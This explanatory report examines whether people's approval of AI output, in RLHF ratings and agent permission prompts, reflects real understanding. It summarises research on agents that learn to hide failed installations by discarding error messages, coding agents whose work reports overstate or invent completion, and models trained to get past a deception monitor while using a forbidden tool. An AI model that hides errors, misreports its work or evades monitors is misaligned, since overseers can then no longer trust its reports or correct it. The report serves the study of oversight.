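# Whether human approval of AI output reflects understanding

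## Approval, understanding and how to tell them apart

People approve AI output in two settings. During training, developers ask people which of a model's answers are better and adjust the model to produce more of the kind people chose. During use, especially when the model works as an agent (an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer), people permit certain actions before the model takes them, or accept its finished work. An approval signal is any recorded act of this sort, such as a comparison, a thumbs up, a granted permission or a sign-off. Developers and overseers treat these signals as evidence that the output was good. That inference holds only if the person's answer depended on what the output contained, which for complicated output usually requires understanding it.

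### Where people give approval

The standard form of approval in training is the paired comparison, in which a rater (a person the developer asks to judge outputs) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, reproduces an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which the rater talks with the model, chooses between two possible replies, and can add notes or an overall rating. Some developers instead have raters score each answer separately, for example from 1 to 5. Approval also comes from ordinary users, who click a thumbs up or down under a reply, choose between two chatbot replies shown side by side, or pick one of several images from an image generator.

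Companies use these clicks both to test models and to train them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices when it tests a new model on a small group of users. In April 2025 it also used thumbs ratings in training GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

AI agents introduced other forms of approval. A permission prompt asks a person to allow one action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally showed one by default before it ran a command or changed a file. With plan approval, the agent lists the steps it intends to take and the person accepts them all at once. Code sign-off happens when someone accepts a finished change into a shared codebase.

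Approval takes the same click across this range, but the work needed to judge the output grows. A rater who compares two short replies has everything on the screen. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), someone approving an agent's actions has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, follow a plan of many steps, and keep in mind the agent's goal, its present state and what it has already done. The paper argues that current interfaces do not support these demands on memory and attention.

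### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model using people's comparisons of answers. Lambert describes the classic recipe in three stages. A freshly trained language model only continues text, so developers first train it on examples of questions and answers until it responds like an assistant. Next, they ask raters to choose between two answers to each prompt and record each choice as a preference label, which marks one answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected".

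From these labels the developers build a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Only the difference affects the probability, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. For each label, training lowers the penalty −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This penalty is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower, so the second case changes the scores more.

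In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers, and the raters influence them only through the reward model.

Much of the information in a rater's judgment is lost before training. Lambert notes that some early projects let raters express the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced it to a binary label for training. Lambert also stresses that a "chosen" answer isn't necessarily correct, since both answers may be wrong and the rater picks the less bad one. The formula also leaves out the rater's reasons. Someone who checked both answers line by line and someone who liked the look of the longer one can produce identical labels, which the penalty above weighs equally.

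RLHF is now one part of a longer process. For mathematics and much programming, developers can reward a model when an automatic check confirms its answer. AI systems also provide some of the preference data that once came from people. Human preference matters most for style and for qualities that are hard to quantify, which leaves raters with the judgments where no automatic check can catch their mistakes.

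### What it takes to understand the thing approved

In this report, comprehension means being able to say, without help, what the approved thing does, why, and what would make it wrong. Suppose an agent requests permission to delete a folder. A person who comprehends the request can say which files would be deleted, why they would be deleted, and what would make the deletion a mistake, such as another program still reading them. The person doesn't need to know how the operating system erases a file.

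Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set a similar standard for anyone who oversees AI work. The person must have three capacities: to test an output beyond its surface plausibility, to rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and to recognise when the task should stop and go to someone else. Strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. The standard does not require full mastery. They say a software developer may forget a language's syntax but must be able to reason about what has to stay true in the program and how it could fail. They insist on checks without AI assistance to establish whether the person could still reason when that assistance is missing, late or in dispute. A person who explains a change with the AI's summary open may only be reading it back.

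*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) offers terms for distinguishing approval from understanding. Lumbroso, who teaches computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, separates two uses of language in delegating work. Cybernetic language steers action, so "Pass the salt" succeeds when someone passes the salt. Epistemic language conveys how things are, and it succeeds when it is answerable to the facts and the hearer can check it. Oversight can follow either pattern. A checkpoint that accepts only "approve" or "reject" works even if the person responding understands nothing about the output. Epistemic oversight requires that someone be able to retrieve and test the grounds for a decision.

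Lumbroso's main worry is text that looks like an explanation but serves only to win approval. For example, an agent might report that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That sentence could be a true account or just a way to head off questions, and the wording would be the same in both cases. Seeing the actual change can help a reviewer tell which it is, as can a reason, such as that the older version refers to a part of the system that no longer exists. That reason would have favoured the older version if the facts had been different. Lumbroso therefore asks that every consequential choice come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that a third party can test it. He calls the opposite a rubber stamp, which he defines as "approval invariant to content".

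One of Lumbroso's cases involves no agent. In Virginia, judges sentencing nonviolent offenders saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to prison for people with low risk scores. Judges complied with the guidelines whether they followed the recommendation or ignored it, and they didn't have to give a written reason either way. An econometric study by Stevenson and Doleac, which Lumbroso cites, found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. A human decided every case, but no single file had to show whether the judge had weighed the recommendation or passed over it out of habit, and the pattern became visible only in the aggregate. Lumbroso concedes that requiring reasons might not have narrowed the gap, since people can write reasons to justify a decision they have already made.

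He proposes a reconstruction test to catch invented reasons. A second reader sees only the record of a decision and predicts whether a stated change in the task would reverse it. The same model then receives the original brief in two fresh runs, one with the change and one without, and the evaluator compares the results with the prediction. In his worked example, an agent recommends a login method for a mobile app and says it would reverse the choice if a security review required that a user could be cut off at the next request. The reader should predict a reversal under that condition, but not if only the app's colours change. If the model keeps its choice when the condition is met, the condition may have been invented.

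The idea is clear, but the evidence for it is limited. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* is a position paper based largely on one practitioner's experience, and Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any case. In an audit of records kept under his own method, all ten reversal conditions examined described the consequences of a mistake but not what would reveal one. The test also cannot establish human understanding, because it scores the agent's record, which can be flawless even if the approver never opened it.

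### When a bare yes may be enough

Nobody proposes that people must understand everything they approve. Lumbroso accepts a one-word approval when the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. He describes commissioning a whole mobile app from AI systems without ever reading the code. He knew what the app was for, tested whether each task worked, and looked at screenshots. He could read and challenge the reasons for the technical choices, but he could not verify them himself.

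*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them. It recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has shown that it is reliable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise holds that good oversight does not require a person to review every action or understand every internal computation, because automatic checks and limited permissions can do part of the work. For example, if an agent edits a draft in a folder that keeps every earlier version, a person who carelessly approves a bad edit can undo it with one click.

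Reversibility and track record are both weaker supports than they look. An action is reversible in practice only if someone notices that it went wrong. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) discuss AI systems that help build other AI systems, where a flaw in the code can pass into a trained model. Removing the flaw then requires retraining the model, and the flaw may never show. They conclude that approval of AI-written output without comprehension is "meaningless". That conclusion is too strong for the draft in the folder, but it fits the case they discuss.

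If a track record consists of earlier approvals by people who did not understand the work, it measures how often the agent pleased them. Lumbroso similarly argues that an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts has learned about the supervisor rather than the task. Lin and colleagues add that when outputs are nearly always right, overseers get little practice at finding faults, which weakens the reasoning skills they need when a rare failure occurs. They expect oversight to collapse abruptly below some threshold of understanding. This claim is theoretical, and they leave it to later research to turn the threshold into a working standard.

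The disagreement comes down to whether anything besides the approval checks the outcome. If tests, audits or consequences expose errors in time to fix them, a person can reasonably approve work they do not understand. When the approval is the last check, its value depends on the approver. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that person must have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the practical ability to stop or change what happens. The European Union's data protection authority, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision does not by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to deflect responsibility for the system's decisions.

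### Four tests

An approval rate is a poor measure of whether people understand what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which adds that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In an invented example where 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a careful reviewer and a careless one could both approve about 97%. The careful reviewer stops 9 of the 10 dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the safe ones, while the careless reviewer reads nothing and refuses 3% of all requests at random.

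| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused, of 10 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Safe requests refused, of 990 | 19.8 | 29.7 |
| Requests approved | 971.2 (97.1%) | 970 (97.0%) |
| Dangerous requests approved | 1 | 9.7 |
| Dangerous share of approved requests | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The two reviewers' approval rates are nearly the same, even though the careless one approves almost ten times as many dangerous requests. Dangerous requests are so rare that how a reviewer handles them barely changes the overall rate. An approval rate alone is therefore no evidence of whether a reviewer understands the requests.

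A better test is whether approval differs between good and bad output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to study it with signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how readily they raise the alarm (response bias). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for sensitivity:

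d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

H is the share of bad items the person catches, FA is the share of good items the person wrongly rejects, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve. The careful reviewer, with H = 0.90 and FA = 0.02, scores about 3.3. The careless reviewer, with 0.03 for both, scores zero. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for this score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other AI output, points out that accuracy can change because the overseer distinguishes good items from bad ones better or because it rejects items more readily, and a single accuracy score cannot show which happened.

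The same theory quantifies the argument from reversibility. The best threshold for refusing depends on how common bad items are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, safe requests outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. If approving a dangerous request is as bad as refusing a safe one, the reviewer should refuse only on evidence that is at least 99 times likelier to come from a dangerous request than from a safe one. If approving a dangerous request is 99 times as bad, the required ratio falls to 1. A reviewer who understands the requests very well may therefore be right to approve almost all of them when mistakes do little harm.

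Testing for discrimination requires known errors, and there are usually few. With one dangerous request in a batch, the raw catch rate can only be 0 or 100%, and the formula returns infinity. The usual correction adds half a count to the catches and one to the total, which makes the two possible results 25% and 75%. This adds no information, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity over several items. The choice of errors also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. They were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. A test made up of visible failures would have overstated their ability. It would also overstate the ability of a reviewer whose only method is to refuse every command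 containing the word "delete".

Another test is to ask the same question again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that RLHF assumes raters have preferences and that the task captures them. Someone with a real preference should give much the same answer a month later, or when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Someone who answered only to be cooperative often will not. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that stable answers can measure the wrong thing. A rater who reads "helpful" as "informative", when the developer meant something else, will still answer consistently. The problem is worse with permission prompts, since a person who always clicks "yes" is perfectly stable. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the person had no view, because someone who picks the same answer in three cases out of four may have a weak but genuine preference.

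The person's verdict should also not simply follow the AI's suggestion. To test this, an experimenter can record the person's judgment before showing the suggestion, or show different suggestions for the same case. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measures of agreement and accuracy do not show whether an interface has changed how much evidence people want before they decide, so the comparison has to include people who work without AI.

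However, following the AI can be the right policy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who receives advice and must decide whether to take it. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, a neutral attitude works best. When the AI is more accurate, leaning towards acceptance improves results, and it helps more the better the person can tell good advice from bad. A person who usually agrees with the AI may therefore understand the case, may have sensibly judged the AI to be the better expert, or may have stopped checking. Frequent disagreement doesn't establish independent judgment either, because a person who rejects advice at random would also appear independent.

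In the remaining test, the approver explains what they approved without help. Only this test measures comprehension as defined above; the other three infer it from patterns in what people approve. For software, Lin and colleagues suggest having the approver walk through what must stay true in a program, or diagnose a bug the examiner has planted, without AI. Bodkin and colleagues propose using such explanations in formal comprehension audits, in which an independent party examines the people responsible for a piece of work.

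An explanation shows what a person knows when examined, which may be more than they knew when they clicked to approve. Lumbroso also puts the least trust in reasons given after a decision to an audience whose expectations are plain. A reviewer may describe a program's design fluently and still miss the one line that breaks it, while an experienced engineer may reliably reject bad changes but struggle to say why. Where an organisation rewards speed, Lin and colleagues expect people to give stock explanations that take as little thought as the click did.

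## What the person approving can and cannot see

Even a careful expert will approve bad work if they can't see the evidence against it. In an early experiment with human feedback, people watched a simulated robot hand from one camera angle and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The problem is larger with language-model agents, because they read web pages, run commands and change files without the person judging the result seeing it.

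*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full theory of what RLHF does under partial observability. This means that the model has access to the whole state of its environment, while the person comparing its behaviour sees only part of it.

### How a partial view enters the reward

The theory starts from what happened, represented as a sequence of states s. For an agent that installs software, the states include which programs it has installed and which attempts have failed. The sequence's true value to the person, G(s), is the sum of the rewards of its states. The person sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and several sequences can produce the same log.

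From the log the person forms a belief B(s | o), a probability for each sequence that might lie behind it. They value the log at the average of the true values, weighted by that belief:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

When they compare two logs, they follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these believed values as the scores:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(V(o) − V(o′))

Ordinary RLHF treats each preference label as a judgment of what happened, even though the person was judging what they thought had happened. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns V, the apparent value of each sequence based on the log it produces, up to a constant. Training then favours the behaviour with the highest average V rather than the highest average G, the true value. Two sequences that leave the same log get the same score, so training does not discourage the worse one. Lang and colleagues show that the result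 also holds for direct preference optimization, which trains the model on preference labels without a separate reward model.

The person in this theory knows that their view is partial and weighs the possibilities. If they also knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly about its environment, their errors would cancel out on average and apparent value would equal true value. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the agent, so a belief about its behavior that was once accurate may no longer be.

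### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The person may overestimate or underestimate a sequence of actions. If V is how good the sequence looks from the log and G is how good it actually is, the overestimation error is V − G when V is higher, the underestimation error is G − V when G is higher, and each is zero otherwise. Averaging each error over everything an agent does gives two numbers, which one can compare with those of the truly best behaviour.

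An agent shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best behaviour, its behaviour appears more valuable and the person overestimates its value more on average. It looks good because the person overestimates it. The term doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive, only that training rewarded behaviour that causes false beliefs.

Overjustification means that the person judging an agent underestimates its behaviour less, on average, than they would underestimate the best behaviour, but the agent's behaviour also has a lower true value. The agent corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work, but doing so does more harm than good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to discuss what to do next. If they spend the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser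 learns more about it but the student gets less help.

The main theorem applies when the state fully determines what the person sees. Suppose RLHF settles on a behaviour that is not truly the best, and the best behaviour is not the one that looks best. Then the behaviour RLHF settles on must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on one identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

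The behaviour that RLHF selects has higher apparent value and lower true value than the best behaviour, so the gap between apparent and true value is larger. Because this gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, the selected behaviour must increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or both.

The theorem gives no estimate of how often this happens or how much harm it does. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which the selected behaviour is worse than it looks but is still the best available, so a gap between appearance and truth does not prove that training selected the wrong behaviour.

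### The installation example

Suppose an agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The attempt has a 50% chance of success, which adds 10 points, while failure subtracts 5. The agent can also append `2> /dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the driver. A hidden failure subtracts 1 more point because the person approving dislikes hidden failures.

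A visible failure is therefore worth −4, a hidden failure −5, and stopping after the driver 1. Suppose someone reads a log that shows only the driver and thinks stopping and a hidden failure are equally likely. They value that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is 2 points better than the visible failure, so they choose it about 88% of the time. If they could see everything, they would choose the visible failure over the hidden one about 73% of the time.

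The table shows the average value of each behaviour over many installations, for this person and for a more suspicious person who thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

| After installing the driver | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, discard errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

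At 50% suspicion, RLHF teaches the agent to discard errors, although this is worth half a point less than showing them. This happens because the person overestimates the value of discarding errors by 1.5 points. RLHF teaches the agent to show errors only when suspicion exceeds five in six, or about 83%. A person who doesn't know that an agent can discard error messages has no suspicion, so the deceptive behaviour appears to them to be worth 6.0 points, twice its true value. Comprehension matters in the theory because what people know about the task affects how they interpret the absence of error messages.

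Suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. If the chance of success is only 10%, the agent should stop after installing the driver, because trying CUDA with visible errors is worth −2.5. But a person with 90% suspicion values the silent log at −4.4. RLHF then teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the person prefers a visible failure to a silence that might hide one. This effect, called overjustification, lowers the agent's score by 3.5 points.

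Lang and colleagues use a second installation example to show how an agent comes to produce needlessly long logs. The agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, and the chance of success is again 50%. An ordinary installation reports errors but prints nothing when it succeeds, so success looks the same as never having tried. A verbose option prints a long log that proves success, but the person finds the log a nuisance, which subtracts 1 point. The next table includes only the points from the NumPy step.

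| After installing Python | True value | Apparent value, silence read as success 10% of the time | Apparent value, 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The doubtful person teaches the agent to print the long log, which loses half a point, while the trusting person teaches it to skip installing NumPy and claim work it never did. Neither rewards the quiet installation that both would prefer. The long log in this example contains real proof, but someone who takes length as a sign of diligence would reward it even without the proof.

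Lang and colleagues checked these predictions in simulation. They fitted a small reward model to a simulated person's choices over all 28 pairs of possible sequences, then computed the best behaviour under that reward. As they varied the penalty and the person's belief, the CUDA agent switched behaviour exactly where predicted, and the NumPy agent did so in all but four settings. This confirms the algebra, but no human rater or language model took part, and real people may not average over possibilities as the formula requires. Lang and colleagues regard their assumption of rational choice as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

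### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Lang and colleagues propose to correct this error by accounting for what the person believed on seeing each log. If developers know those beliefs, they can work backwards from the labels to the true values. In the NumPy example, they can infer from the doubtful person's choices that a silent log is worth 0.5 to that person, and from choices about other logs that skipping NumPy is worth 0. If the person, on seeing a silent log, gives a quiet success a probability of 10%, then the value x of a quiet success must satisfy 0.1x + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, so x is 5. The agent can now learn that it should install NumPy quietly.

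The simulations compared ordinary RLHF with this corrected version in four settings where ordinary RLHF had gone wrong. The corrected version produced the truly best behaviour in three. It failed for the CUDA agent at 50% suspicion, because a *successful* installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. The person's choices therefore depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If they believe the two are equally likely, a true reward of 10 for each produces the same labels as −80 for the ordinary success and 100 for the one with errors suppressed. A reward model that learned the second pair would push the agent to suppress errors every time.

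More comparisons don't help, because the difference never affects any choice. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. Here ker B contains every change to the values of sequences that cancels out in all the person's belief-weighted averages, and im Γ contains the changes that could come from assigning a reward to each state. If only zero belongs to both, the labels determine the true values up to a constant. Otherwise the developer needs another basis for choosing among rewards that fit the labels equally well. Another example in the paper shows that some of these rewards can be worse than making no correction. One of the three successes in the simulations also had such an ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

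The repair also requires the developer to know the approver's beliefs. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief lead to small errors in the reward. A developer who assumed 11% in the NumPy example would value the quiet success at about 4.5 instead of 5. One who assumed 50% would value it at 1. The quiet installation would then seem worth nothing on average, and the agent would go back to printing the long log.

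Nobody can list a person's beliefs about every possible state of a computer, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses features that matter to the person and does not require an exact model of their beliefs. The developer's model only has to "cover" the real one, meaning that a single translation of its features must recover both what was true and what the person believed. Ordinary RLHF assumes that these are always the same, so it fails this condition whenever the evaluator is mistaken.

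One of the paper's examples is a vulnerability in code that the evaluator fails to detect. If the evaluator never notices this kind of vulnerability, their choices do not show how much they would mind it, and even a perfect model of their beliefs would not reveal this. If they notice it in some short programs, their choices there show how much they mind it, and the developer could apply that information to longer programs in which they miss it. To obtain the evaluator's beliefs, the paper proposes using the internal representations of a large pretrained model adapted to resemble the evaluator, but it does not test the idea.

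Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that belief models need someone to specify the beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train a monitor, a second model that reads the agent's full record and cites evidence of deception, while a third model checks the accusations. In one task, three small open models answered search questions and had access to a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. After training on the final outcome alone, the models used the tool in at least 99.7% of cases. With the trained monitor, they stopped using it and answered 38–47% of the questions correctly. When the monitor was not trained further, two of the three models learned to get past it and used the tool about 100% of the time.

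This approach doesn't require knowing anyone's beliefs, but it works only if the record contains the evidence and the checking model is accurate enough. Lang and colleagues suggest a compromise that takes fewer resources, in which evaluators inspect a few cases in full and judge the rest from a partial view.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) proves that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals sometimes does best by withholding information. For instance, if people make more mistakes when they have all the details, the assistant can help by leaving some out. The result depends on the shared goals. An assistant trained to look good could leave out the same details for its own advantage, and the person would see no difference.

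### A command without its consequences

At a permission prompt, the person approving sees the text of a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed commands without their effects on files. The study gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. The prompt doesn't show that code.

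If a harmless script and a harmful one produce the same prompt, nobody can tell them apart from the prompt alone, so the sensitivity score d′ is zero for novices and experts alike. Approval may still be reasonable if harmful scripts are rare enough, given the damage they can do. But that approval is based on what setup scripts are usually like, not on knowledge of this one. An expert's advantage is knowing that the file is worth opening.

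A reviewer who opens one file may still miss a harm that depends on earlier steps. An agent might have permission to read a salary file and permission to post in a company chat, though nobody would permit it to post the salaries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares approval screens for such cases. The conventional screen in that comparison omits the action's arguments, the relevant policy, the earlier actions and the cumulative consequences, so the reviewer has to remember or guess all four.

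The person approving an action must also predict its consequences, because it has not happened yet. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training with feedback given in hindsight, distinguishes this from the problem Lang and colleagues study. A user may see everything relevant during a conversation and still misjudge what will follow from it. Someone who approves a script faces both difficulties, since they haven't seen the code and don't know what its effects will lead to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners wanted to know whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A person often can't tell any of these things from the text of a command.

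### A summary written by the agent

The theory assumes that what the person sees depends only on the state of the environment. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out cases where an AI system reports on its own work, such as one that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. Coding agents routinely give such reports. In the CUDA example, the agent had to alter a command to hide a failed installation, but in a summary it can leave the failure out.

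Developers rarely follow an agent's every action, so they often rely mainly on its final report to learn what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session they describe, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured the tables would exist. But the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment. The agent had made a real change, so someone who glanced at the edited files could easily have believed the report. The user found out when the same errors came back.

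When an agent's report is wrong, it tends to overstate what the agent did. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. In that study, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success.

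*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested how far agents can be trusted when they claim to have reviewed every file. Twelve models reviewed sets of files, and a file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Even if the agents had reported all 366 complete reviews as complete, fewer than half of their claims of a complete review would have been true. The false claims also hid worse reviews, since agents that made them missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

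Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from its author's experience, that AIs oversell their work mostly on larger and harder tasks, where a summary is most useful and hardest to check. One would expect this pattern if training rewarded work for looking good, but none of these studies traces it to human approval, and an automatic grader that accepted claims of success would reward the same behaviour. Experiments that train models on raters' approval test the link more directly.

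A reviewer who sees only the final reply can seem to catch errors that the reply doesn't reveal. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into the records of a simulated customer-support agent, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four types of fault left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged. An AI judge that saw only the request and the reply could not tell runs with these faults from the matching faultless runs. It flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the faultless runs just as often.

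When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than matching faultless ones, rather than 100 points more often. Even the judge that checked each step caught only 9 of 50 promises that Mohammadi invented and added to the reply. These judges were AI models, and people may divide their attention differently.

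## Whether raters hold the preferences they record

Even when raters can see everything they need, their choice may not express a preference. They may have no view about which answer is better, or may form one on the spot from whatever stands out.

### What a preference label should measure

RLHF assumes that raters have preferences, that the task captures them, and that combining many ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Other researchers had already challenged the last assumption, since people with different values can disagree without anyone making a mistake. No method of averaging can recover a preference that a rater never had, and in a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether the preferences exist in the first place.

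Doubts about whether raters hold the preferences they record come from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers correlated so weakly that many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. Researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results of a survey can change sharply when it offers "I don't know" as an option.

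In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using the considerations then on their mind. The same person may choose A over B but give B the higher score on a numerical scale. People also choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds, which they illustrate with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person gave identical replies to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points.

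| Kind of response | How it arises | Example from PRISM | Cases, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but must answer | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever is salient | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
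| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Each kind of response calls for different treatment. Developers should leave out non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix tasks that confuse raters, and train on genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore reject the reply that a reward model could solve the problem by accounting better for random noise.

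The counts in the table don't show how common each kind is, because the analysis left out everyone who scored a reply consistently. The sorting is also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of such exchanges as non-attitudes. Some people's use of the scale may also drift. Someone who gives a greeting 50 on Monday and 100 on Friday might still rank any two greetings in the same order on both days, and most RLHF relies on such comparisons.

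### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often raters contradict themselves by finding pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. But the replies were identical in only 65 of those 136, and different replies may deserve different scores. The rate also depends on which pairs the analysis includes, as a robustness check on 43,933 pairs gave 55%.

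The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people responded to a prompt's meaning or its wording. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three made the same request in different words. For those three, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

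The largest difference came from one person who rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. The first was about overriding "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms, and the second was about manipulating "boron levels" while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both requests are dangerous, but a rater who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor has to judge them by how alarming the words sound. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise suspect that raters without technical knowledge produce non-attitudes when they judge technical harm.

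The example is ambiguous because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the 100 raters as a group distinguished between them, giving the two versions average scores of about 80 and 65. A pair of plain questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives produced large differences in only 5% of cases, compared with 22% and 24% for the two technical pairs. This may be because people are less consistent about what they don't understand, but nearly everyone rated the Goldman Sachs questions close to zero, which left little room for inconsistency.

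### What filtering the raters removes

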